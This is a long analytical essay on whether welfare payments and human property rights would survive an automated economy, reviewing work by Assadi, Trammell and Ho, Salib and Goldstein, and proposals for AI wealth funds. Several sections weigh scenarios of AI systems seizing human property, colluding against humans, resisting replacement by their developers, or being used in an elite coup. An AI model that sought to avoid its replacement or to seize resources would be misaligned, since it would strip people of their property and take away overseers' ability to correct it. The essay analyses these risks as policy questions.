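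The reanalysis is persuasive because the effect appeared when governments began to receive the money, as the theory predicts, but it has not ended the dispute. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) used several measures of democracy and civil liberties and found no robust long-run effect of oil income. Ross's review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), maintains that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

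Even if Ross is right, these studies support only part of the argument about AI. They mostly measure whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether democracies that grow rich from oil stop being democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

They also measure democracy rather than payments to citizens, which vary greatly between oil states. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

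Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of rebellion. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. So a government can pay people generously without needing their work or taxes, but it may do so only because it fears they will rebel.

Saudi Arabia is a more recent example. In 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, its king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. In 2020 the government tripled its sales tax to 15% and stopped a cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals (about $267) a month for state employees. The collapse in oil prices that year explains these measures at least as well as any decline in the threat of revolt.

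### Do promises lapse when the need goes?

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory does not straightforwardly support the claim that promises of redistribution lapse once the threat of revolt has passed, because in their account the vote exists to keep redistribution going after that point. They assume that elites cannot take the vote back. Coups happen, but once people have votes and parties, it is hard to exclude them again. Kulveit and colleagues think that automation would make this easier.

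Governments have sometimes reversed extensions of the vote and sometimes kept them. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup the following year. In Britain, the vote survived long after the riots of the 1830s, and benefits grew. The British case is more encouraging, but British elites needed workers and soldiers throughout, so it isn't evidence of what happens when that need disappears.

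A better test is how governments now treat people who do no paid work. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI and robots that could replace most human work), Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that the pessimists may be "too fatalistic". Essentially every developed country makes large payments to people who are old, disabled or destitute. The rich keep paying partly because they enforce the rules on one another. If one evades tax, the others' taxes pay for the courts that make him comply. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent this from continuing indefinitely.

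They concede that a shock, or a new bargain among the wealthy, could upset such an arrangement. They add that, by the same reasoning, robot owners might all keep giving to charity because each expected the others to insist on it, but nobody proposes to rely on that.

There is also a good objection to the comparison. Old and disabled people have relatives who work. If the state stopped paying pensions, many workers would have to support their parents, so pensions protect workers' budgets too. Most workers also expect to grow old and know they could become disabled, so they are paying for a system they may use. The owners of an automated economy would have neither reason to fund a basic income, since they could easily support their own relatives and would not expect to need the income themselves.

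How governments treat people without this protection is therefore more informative. The United States pays Supplemental Security Income to disabled and elderly people with almost no other income, some of whom have never worked and have no family to help them. The programme has run since 1974, and its payments rise with prices. But the maximum for a single person in 2025 was $967 a month, about three quarters of the official poverty line. Congress also left the limit on a recipient's savings at $2,000 from 1989 to at least 2025, while prices more than doubled.

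Foreign aid is a harsher test, since the recipients cannot vote or strike in the country that pays. People will pay something for strangers who have no power over them, but far less than for fellow citizens. Rich countries gave about 0.3% of national income in aid in 2024, compared with about a fifth spent on benefits and services at home. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025.

Habit and law can keep a payment going long after its purpose has gone. The United States paid a pension for service in its Civil War until 2020, when the last recipient, a soldier's daughter, died. She received $73.13 a month. But a government that recruits soldiers has a reason to keep its promises to former soldiers, and it would lose that reason if it automated its army.

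Some theorists think that elites never pay more than they must. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) describes an elite that redistributes exactly as much as the threat of revolution requires. In 2019 the United States and Finland had almost the same Gini coefficient for income before taxes and benefits, 0.505 and 0.512. Taxes and benefits reduced it to 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland.

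This shows how much governments can vary redistribution. But it is poor evidence that fear of revolution sets the level, since Finland is not noticeably closer to revolution than the United States. Stronger unions and left-wing parties are a likelier explanation for the difference. That explanation is only partly reassuring, because unions depend on people having jobs.

### When payers would stop

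A simple inequality, offered only as an illustration, combines these motives. Payers continue as long as

T < R + V,

where T is what the transfer costs them, R is what resistance would cost them if they stopped, and V is the value they place on paying, out of sympathy, principle or habit. The table gives invented figures as percentages of national output.

| Situation | T | R | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
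| Today | 20 | 25 | 2 | They pay |
| Output grows tenfold | 6 | 1 | 2 | They stop |
| Output grows thirtyfold | 2 | 1 | 2 | They pay |
| Output grows thirtyfold, transfer stays at 20% of output | 20 | 1 | 2 | They stop |

In the tenfold case, most households have lost their wages, so the transfer has to be three times as large as today in real terms, but it takes only 6% of the larger output. Recipients can no longer strike and machines do the policing, so resistance would cost the payers only 1%. Automation has lowered the left side of the inequality from 20 to 6 and the right side from 27 to 3, so the payers stop. If output grows thirtyfold, the same transfer costs only 2%, and they would pay it almost entirely out of goodwill.

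With these figures, the payers stop paying unless output grows more than twentyfold, which would take over eleven years even at 30% annual growth. The most dangerous period would therefore come after people lose their leverage but before the economy has grown enough to make supporting them cheap. If resistance cost the payers nothing and they valued the transfer at only 0.3% of output, roughly what rich countries give in aid, output would have to grow 200-fold for payments to continue.

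As the economy grows, a transfer that keeps recipients at a fixed standard of living takes up a smaller share of output, while a transfer set as a percentage of output does not. Elites might therefore tolerate a fixed transfer but abolish one tied to output. Recipients would then be comfortable by today's standards but have a shrinking share of wealth, and probably of political influence.

Even a fixed standard of living might become expensive to provide. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If that doubled the cost of the transfer in the thirtyfold case, the cost would rise to 4% of output and the payers would stop paying. Military competition could also threaten the transfer by making governments less willing to spend on anything else.

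The inequality treats payers as a single person who can stop at will. They would have to agree among themselves, win a vote or seize power, and officials would keep paying in the meantime. A few owners, with the concentrated interest Pierson described, might manage this better than taxpayers do today. The inequality also assumes that people still control the AI systems, which might otherwise ignore both payers and recipients.

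Entrenching a guarantee can make it harder for a government to stop paying, and a court ruling could give hesitant officials a reason to refuse an order to stop. Trammell and Ho also mention a more physical method, giving citizens devices that could switch off some of the machines, much as workers can now withdraw their labour. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly.

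Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that workers who expect to lose their leverage to machines would do best to bargain for such protection while employers and armies still need them. Similarly, people won the vote while they could still threaten revolt, and they kept it afterwards.

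## Whether owners keep their property when they no longer produce anything

Shareholders can be paid without the legislature voting on it, but they need someone to enforce their rights. If machines produced everything, human owners would contribute nothing that the machines, or whoever controlled them, needed. Several writers argue that property rights would survive even then, because anyone strong enough to seize property would also own some and would not want to set a precedent for seizing it.

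### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi makes this case in *The case for AI property rights* (2025). He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He proposes that AI systems with lasting goals of their own should be able to earn wages, refuse work, sign contracts and own assets. People might do no work and support themselves with their land, shares and bonds.

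1. A complex economy needs secure property, because people stop working and investing when others can take what they earn.
2. Seizing everything that one group owns makes other owners fear that they will be next.
3. AI systems will enter the existing economy gradually, as many systems with different abilities, and will own property themselves.
4. They will therefore lose more than they gain by seizing human property, even when people no longer produce anything.

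Assadi illustrates the second premise with Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they leave the property alone mainly because seizing it would make every other owner worry. Divided among all other Americans, $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 each. American households own roughly $170 trillion, so they would lose the whole gain if fear reduced the value of their property by 0.6%.

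In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi cites war communism in support of the first premise. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest fell by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people.

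The Russian collapse is weak evidence about the effects of expropriating idle owners. The country was also fighting a civil war, and the peasants who grew less because the state took their surplus were producers. Japan's post-war land reform left landlords, who mostly collected rent, with almost no real compensation, and the economy then grew rapidly.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace explains why the fear might restrain even a powerful majority. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must first recruit a majority, and risks punishment while doing so. If the plan succeeds, the robbers belong to a smaller group that has just shown how easy robbery is. But Grace also warns that examples like Alaska prove little, because sympathy could explain them just as well as law does. She suggests looking at people the majority dislikes, such as criminals and hated minorities.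 She thinks law protects them too, though she had not studied the question closely.

A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each system's holdings grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). If the seizure also creates a chance p that a system will later lose everything, it gains on average only if

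(1 − p)/(1 − h) > 1, or p < h.

If people owned 20% of all wealth, a system would accept a 15% risk of having its own property seized next in order to take theirs. If they owned 1%, even a 2% risk would deter it. Fighting and lost output would make seizure even less attractive. But if the systems thought people were a special case, they would see almost no risk of being next, and almost any seizure would pay.

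### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on law much earlier, in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009). Experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson compared the problem to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree would look for friends, low prices and protection from theft, and would give little thought to the residents' moral opinions. He thought that if robots became vastly more capable than people, people could likewise live among them on a "retirement income" from their property.

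His condition is that robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that using enforceable contracts, in which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties, would be easier than proving that every future AI will have benign values.

The comparison with retirees leaves out two things that help protect them. They spend money that local people want to earn, and they can move elsewhere. People in a fully automated economy might have neither advantage.

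In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh Patel extends the idea to welfare benefits. An American with a six-figure income pays roughly 20% of it to support old people because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse. Patel thinks AI systems might pay tax for the same reason, if the rate were tolerable and the law also protected them. A basic income would then depend as much as shares on AI systems accepting the law.

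### Peace through trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, also argues that AI systems should have property rights, but for a different reason. It starts from present law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the system will want to prevent this. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

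Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, so that they and people can make many small exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer drug. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not help, because the destroyed side could not sue over the breach. If an AI system could gain either $100 billion by seizing human assets today or $10 billion a year from trade, trade would earn it more after ten years, ignoring interest.

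This argument requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might have something to sell for longer than many expect, even if machines become better at everything. If an AI system can spend an hour either cleaning a laboratory or doing research worth $1,000, it gains by paying a person $100 to do the cleaning. But if another machine can do the cleaning for $1, nobody will pay a person enough to live on.

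Assadi's argument does not depend on people selling their labour. Owners could still lease land or power stations to AI systems, but a system that could safely take a power station would have no reason to rent it. Trade in assets therefore cannot explain why property is secure, because it depends on property already being secure.

Assadi also claims that a right to wages would encourage companies to align their systems, or make them pursue the goals their developers intended, because a company could recover its training costs only if the system chose to hand over some of its pay. Filan objected that a company able to make a system do this could also make it respect people's property directly. Assadi replied that the values of later generations of AI may drift, and that property rights would matter when they did.

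### Three threats to an owner

AI systems might seize human property for their own purposes, or a government or small elite might seize it using AI systems that obey orders. People might also keep everything they own while their share of a growing economy shrinks (lawful dilution). The arguments that property rights will last apply differently to each of these cases.

| Argument | Seizure by AI systems | Seizure by a state or elite | Lawful dilution |
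|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being next | Strong if many systems own property and people are not an obvious exception | Some, if rulers need other owners to invest | None |
| Reliance on a common law | Some, if AI systems need the same law themselves | Some, while courts can enforce rulings | None |
| Continuing trade | Strong while people have something to sell | Little | Some, if people can save what they earn |

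### Drawing the line at people who produce nothing

Filan objects mainly to the second premise, because AI systems could agree to seize property only from those who produce nothing. Every system that still did useful work would then be safe and have no reason to stop investing.

Assadi replied that AI systems will become obsolete too. A system that is useful today may, like a retired person, own assets but have no work in twenty years, and it would not want a rule that the idle lose everything. He also asked why people could not receive upgrades if AI systems could avoid obsolescence that way. Filan thought that developers could design machines to be upgraded, whereas evolution did not design brains that way.

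Assadi and Filan also considered a group of AI systems that would never become obsolete and did 60% of the work. Assadi thought the systems doing the other 40% might strike or demand higher pay if they saw people lose their property. Filan pointed out that the stronger group could destroy the weaker systems and run copies of itself on their computers, so it would gain more from conquest than human armies do. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could threaten to wreck the computers before the stronger group took them. He accepted that nobody yet knows how well owners would protect such computers.

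The reply about obsolescence holds only for systems that care what happens to them after they stop working. Filan noted that developers have little reason to build an AI that wants to retire. A system might also be content to pass its assets to a successor with the same goals.

Grace identified the same weakness in her own argument. If an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else, a seizure looks like a special case, and other owners have less reason to fear the next one. She therefore thought it would be dangerous to give people and AI systems separate laws. Having many kinds of AI, and mixtures of human and machine, with trade and friendship between them, would help. Banning the sale of certain assets to AI systems would prevent people from losing them in bad bargains, but it would also create such a boundary by marking those assets as the property of a separate group.

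American history suggests that a government can protect one group's property for a long time while taking another's. The United States took most Native American land without making white farmers fear for their own.

### Tasmania and the Cherokees

Assadi argues that conquerors have seldom taken everything, in response to people who expect AI systems to seize human property and often cite encounters between societies with very different technology. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He also recounts a story from one chronicle, in which the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their farms into pasture until an adviser suggested taxing them instead.

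Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest exception. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years before Europeans arrived around 1800. The settlers killed many Tasmanians in a colonial war, and the government moved most of the survivors to a small island, where the majority died. Assadi gives two reasons why people might fare better with AI. The gap in technology in Tasmania was enormous from the start, and the settlers and the Tasmanians shared no system of property, whereas AI systems would begin inside ours.

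He also says that the settlers could not negotiate because the Tasmanians had no government, but this is doubtful. In the early 1830s an official envoy persuaded many of the remaining Tasmanians to stop fighting, and the historian Henry Reynolds argued that they did so in return for promises the colonial government broke.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi, because they did share a legal order with the people who dispossessed them. They had treaties with the United States, adopted its methods of farming and set up a similar government. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokees who remained to move west.

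Assadi considers their removal irrational even for the United States, because other tribes learned not to trust it and fought harder. He may be right, but owners still lose their property when the people who take it miscalculate. AI systems might predict the consequences of seizure better, but they might also have goals that make it worthwhile despite these consequences.

Partial seizure is a more serious problem for his theory. Before the removals, Thomas Jefferson hoped tribes would take up modern farming, which Assadi says might have needed only a tenth of their land. Under his plan, the government would press them to trade the rest for tools and training. Assadi calls this plan economically rational, though not just. By that standard, rational AI systems might leave a household with a tenth of its shares, which would cut its yearly income from $10,000 to $1,000.

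Seizures can also spread. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that once one did, others would follow. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least one would seize property first is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Assadi found this worrying, but thought the other systems might police offenders to protect the property they all relied on.

### Legal title without force

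Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compares relying on property law to writing a claim of ownership on an index card and waving it at the sea. Jan Kulveit describes faith in property as a second stage of denial, which people reach after they accept that their labour will lose its value. His *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticises economists for assuming that advanced AI will leave the basic structure of society much as it is. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both men's remarks on property on his blog, thezvi, and adds that AI systems could respect one another's property and still take humans' property.

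Yudkowsky's comparison is decisive if one AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined. That AI would not need other owners to invest, so it would have no reason to avoid frightening them. Assadi agrees that property rights could not restrain it. But he puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without new chips, at 5–10%. He expects AI to join the economy gradually, partly because models in 2025 had uneven abilities and could win programming contests but struggled to book a flight. Models have since become much better at such practical tasks.

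If there are many AI systems, Assadi can answer Yudkowsky that the force behind a legal document would come from other owners rather than from the document itself, as it does now when the police protect a small shareholder. Mowshowitz's objection is stronger, because those owners could adopt a rule that protects them and excludes people. Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) likewise argues that AI systems might have their own system of property, to which people would not be parties.

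Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and that alliances would probably include both people and machines. He thinks denying AI systems legal rights would make them more likely to unite against people. He also compares people to a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man could not operate Amazon's software or understand its corporate structure, but Amazon does not take his cart. However, a state stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller, so the comparison supports Assadi's argument only if AI systems would maintain a similar authority over themselves.

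In the interview, Assadi guessed that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement would be 5–10% if AI systems received property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Even by his estimate, property rights would remove only about half of the risk.

### Seizure by a state or a small elite

Lermen asks whether the head of an AI company who had a superintelligent system that obeyed him would resign because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. If he would not, the other shareholders' rights would be worth little either.

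The blogger Scott Alexander replied to *On Owning Galaxies* that such a coup would be difficult. The chief executive would have to get the company's safety researchers to secretly change its models, avoid prison, and stay far enough ahead of every rival. He would probably need help from officials and other business leaders, who are already wealthy and would want money to keep its value. Other commenters answered that Stalin had gained control by appointing loyal subordinates, and that new elites have often displaced old ones when technology changed. A committee that controlled the most advanced AI might protect its own members' fortunes and ignore ordinary shareholders.

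Rulers who need private investment have a reason not to seize property, because other owners would fear being next and invest less. A ruler whose machines built more machines could do without that investment. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched.

Even governments that need investors can seize a lot of property without causing an economic collapse. Argentina, Hungary and Poland all took over pension savings, and none had a fall in output close to Russia's. They targeted one kind of asset and offered pension rights in exchange, so other owners could believe their property was safe. People would need courts and elections to protect them from this sort of seizure, and both depend on human institutions keeping control of the machines that enforce their decisions.

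### Dilution without seizure

Owners can also lose their position while everyone obeys the law. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of Europe's capital and dominated its governments. They could have invested in factories and railways, but much of the growth went to new businesses founded by other people. Within one or two centuries the aristocracy had lost most of its economic importance, and in several countries this happened without a revolution.

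Today's shareholders might do better by holding an index fund, which buys a small part of every large listed company. But an index fund generally cannot buy shares in a company until the company lists them, and its founders may have captured most of the growth by then. These small losses add up. If new owners captured 1% of the economy from existing owners in each round of investment, the original owners' share would fall to about 61% after 50 rounds. At 10% per round, it would fall to about 0.5%.

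A household does not have to become poorer when its share of the economy shrinks. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year and the household's investments grow by 20%, after inflation and spending. In 20 years, $250,000 becomes about $9.6 million, though the household's share of the economy falls by 80%. If machines make food, clothes and medicine cheaply, the household could live very well.

Land might be the exception. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson observes that other people's richer descendants might outbid one's own for scarce things such as a sea view. AI systems might also want land for data centres and power plants. If rents rose as fast as the economy in the example above, a flat that now costs $20,000 a year would cost $3.8 million. The household's $9.6 million would pay about $383,000 a year at a 4% payout. A family that owned its home would owe no rent, but if a $300,000 house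 rose in value at the same rate, a 1% property tax on it would be $570,000 a year.

Lermen warns that a far more intelligent system could also take people's property legally, by persuading them to sign it away. Laws against theft would not protect them, though a ban on selling the property might.

Giving AI systems the right to own property would probably speed up dilution, since they could save and reinvest their wages faster than people could. When a reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked online whether AI systems would soon own everything, the reply was that this depended largely on whether people kept an advantage in producing something. Assadi expects AI systems to own most property eventually, whatever rights people give them.

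Dilution could still make seizure less likely. In the calculation above, AI systems have less to gain from seizure when humans hold a smaller share of wealth, so the risk of being next matters more. Mowshowitz predicts the converse, that AI systems would eventually take human property if people did not lose their wealth fast enough. People might therefore be safest from seizure once their share was too small to be worth taking, but they would then have less money to compete for land or influence the law.

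## Proposals to share AI wealth, tested against the same threats

During 2026 the AI company OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump all suggested giving Americans a share of the wealth that AI companies create. None of their ideas had become law by early December. In most versions the government would own the shares in these companies, and residents would have only as much claim to the income as Congress granted them.

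### Shares in the government's hands

In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold long-term assets in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens (Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI promised "every citizen" a stake, but that could mean either shares that people own or payments from a state-owned fund. It also left policymakers and companies to work out where the money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "early and exploratory". In August, OpenAI awarded grants to 14 outside projects to test and develop them (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

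The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested two sources of money. One is a yearly levy on large companies of 2.5% of their value, paid in shares. This would give the fund 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27, if no Congress stopped it. The other is a gift to the government of 5% of each leading AI company's shares, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). The Fulcrum estimates that these gifts would be worth around $800 billion in total. OpenAI discussed its own donation with the government, but they had not agreed on final terms, according to Free Press Journal.

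Trump liked the general idea, telling reporters on 5 June, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for passing shares in AI companies on to the public. Donated shares would be federal property. Officials would have to pay any dividends into the Treasury, and only Congress could appropriate the money, so a president could not create a lasting payment just by making a deal with the companies.

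Only Sanders has put his proposal into legal language. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require a company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Its existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company, and would probably argue in court that this was a taking rather than a tax.

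The shares would go into a trust fund at the Treasury, and a seven-person commission would manage them and cast the shareholder votes. Households would have no guaranteed payment, because the bill only authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's value each year, and Congress would still have to vote for the money. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of cheques. A later Congress could repeal the Act by an ordinary vote and sell the shares.

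Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June, according to the U.S. Senate record. Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some large public pension plans will profit from AI companies sooner. But most of these plans promise their members a set pension, so a windfall would mainly reduce taxpayers' contributions.

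### Taxes, personal shares and company pledges

South Korea's proposed "citizen dividend" would share the gains of the AI boom with the public in cash. If taxes funded it, the state would not need to own any shares, but the payment would depend on the annual budget. Under the constitution, the National Assembly can remove an item from the budget but cannot add a new one without the government's consent, so either the Assembly or the government could stop the payment.

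Universal basic capital (UBC) would give people the assets themselves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reviews several versions. In one, large companies would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution would depend on its sales in the country, so a company could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters.

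The legal strength of universal basic capital depends on what people receive. If they received ordinary company shares, directors would set the dividends and owners would have the usual protection against seizure, though Congress could stop distributing more shares. A supershare would be a new kind of claim, which Congress might be able to change as freely as Social Security. No country has given all its citizens enough capital to live on. The nearest American programme, Trump Accounts, covers only children and deposits far too little for that.

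A company could also bind itself by contract. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with world output. Suppose a company promised 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is now about $120 trillion, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. If the company made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe 20% of the $800 billion above the threshold, or $160 billion, which is about $20 for each person in the world. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

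Under a Windfall Clause, the company would keep title to its assets, and the contract would set the payout. No legislature would have to approve the contract, but the company and the other party could agree to change it. The people meant to benefit could sue only if the contract gave them that right.

OpenAI's own history shows how such a promise can change. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and its non-profit parent was to receive everything above the caps. A restructuring in October 2025, whose terms the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed, removed the caps. In exchange, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, which was then worth some $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold. But it gave up its claim to almost all of the most extreme profits, which a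 Windfall Clause is meant to share. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* now recommends studying windfall mechanisms and public wealth funds, partly through pilots.

### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

Sanders's office says his fund would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. If Congress halved the payout rate, each person would get $515. If share prices also halved, each would get $257. At a 5% payout, Altman's smaller proposed fund would pay each person $118 a year.

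To pay everyone $10,000 a year at 5%, a fund would need $68 trillion, almost ten times the $7 trillion that Sanders's office expects. Even the $7 trillion is uncertain. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion. Half of that is less than $4 trillion, and at Alphabet and Meta the levy would apply only to the AI businesses. To reach $7 trillion, much of the fund would have to come from chipmakers and other suppliers.

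Fortune (2026) asks how the government would earn an income from companies that need all their cash to grow. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. All S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in 2024. If AI companies paid out 1% of their value instead of 5%, the fund would receive only $70 billion, or $206 per person.

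The commission might sell shares to make up the difference, which would reduce later payments. If it sold 4% of its holdings every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to 22% in twenty years.

Payments would also be volatile. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would base each payout on the fund's average value over a single year. Alaska uses a five-year average to limit withdrawals from its fund, so a crash takes much longer to have its full effect there. Losses would reduce households' payments, though the sponsor's summary of the bill says the companies, not the federal government, would bear them. The summary is right in the sense that the government would not have bought the shares.

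### Payments that keep up with growth

A fixed payment would avoid these swings but become trivial in a fast-growing economy. American output is now about $92,000 per person, so a $1,000 payment is 1.1% of it. If output per person grew by 10% a year for twenty years, it would reach about $619,000, and $1,000 would be less than 0.2% of it. A $1,000 payment that grew as fast as output would by then be about $6,700.

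Growiec and colleagues argue that a payment should follow income from capital in particular. In their model, production needs physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and it needs instructions, which can come from people or AI. The two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. One version of their formula, with simple numbers filled in, is

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/S),

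where Y is output, K is capital and S is the supply of instructions. In a competitive market, capital's share of income is then S/(S + K). When the two are equal, capital gets 50%. Once AI can do every essential task, instructions become cheap to copy while computers and robots still take time and materials to build. If S grows to nine times K, capital gets 90%, and at 99 times it gets 99%.

Wages and the income from AI software would both shrink as a share of the economy. A payment tied to wages would therefore not keep up with economic growth. Neither would one financed by a "token tax" on the use of AI models, which the economists rank as the least effective of the taxes they consider. That result depends on software becoming abundant. If a few developers could keep charging high prices for the best models, a token tax would raise money for longer. The economists deliberately leave such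 market power out of their analysis.

The model also matters for what a public fund should own. If most of the income goes to hardware, a fund with shares only in AI developers might miss it. Sanders's fund would include chips, data centres and robots, and OpenAI's would invest more widely still.

A universal basic income (UBI) financed by a tax on capital can give people the same income as UBC. Suppose two people receive $10,000 and $190,000 a year from capital. If the state taxes both at 50% and divides the money equally, they end up with $55,000 and $145,000. They would end up with the same amounts if the state instead took half of each person's capital and divided it equally between them. But UBC grows automatically with the capital stock, whereas a UBI needs a formula that follows capital income. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a formula that raises the UBI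 more slowly. They also expect more tax evasion under a UBI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that governments cap the number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to build them, and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to evade than a tax on profits. But the scheme would require international agreement on the cap, and the dividend would still depend on governments continuing to pay it.

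Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell or accumulate UBC holdings, or inequality would return. They assume throughout their analysis that AI systems do not take over.

### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control they give people over capital, because a claim that relies on somebody else's continued cooperation may not last. Their ranking runs from least control to most:

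1. Philanthropy gives people whatever the owners choose to donate.
2. Under UBI, people can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies.
3. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves.
4. Under UBC, people vote their own shares and receive dividends without the state in between.
5. In the most extreme version of UBC, people also have devices that let them direct, shut down or even destroy particular machines.

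Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the order is only approximate. Citizens might have more influence through a democratic state that voted half of a company's shares as a block than as millions of small shareholders. Individual investors in American companies typically vote less than a third of their shares. UBC shares might also come without voting rights.

People who received a UBI could buy shares with it, so the state would not have to give them capital directly. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why it might do so anyway. People used to living on wages might save too little. If a few owners commanded armies of drones, everyone else would be in danger, so wide ownership would protect even people who owned nothing. A public fund could also invest in private companies that don't accept small investors.

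The off-switches are meant to replace the strike, but one person might be able to use a switch without the collective action a strike requires. If each of 340 million owners had a one-in-a-million chance per year of shutting down a machine by mistake or out of malice, there would be about 340 shutdowns a year. Some might affect a hospital or a power station. Hackers could attack the devices, and owners could use them for extortion. Companies would also hesitate to build a plant that strangers could destroy.

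Requiring, say, 10,000 owners to agree before a machine stopped would prevent most accidental shutdowns, but it would also give a hostile government time to find the organisers. Trammell and Ho think the state might be able to install such devices more cheaply than individuals could. If it did, it would know how they worked and might keep a way to disable them, which would defeat their purpose. Voting shares are a much safer form of control, though they depend on courts to enforce the outcome of votes.

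### The designs against six threats

The judgments in the table apply to each design in its most likely form. "Public fund" covers the proposals of OpenAI, Sanders and Trump, on the assumption that the government holds the shares. "Personal shares" means UBC in ordinary company shares.

| Threat | Cash from the budget (UBI, South Korea) | Public fund | Personal shares (UBC) | Company pledge (Windfall Clause) |
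|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile legislature | Weak: an ordinary vote ends it | Weak: the payout needs a yearly vote | Fairly strong against seizure, weak against taxes | Fairly strong: no public vote needed |
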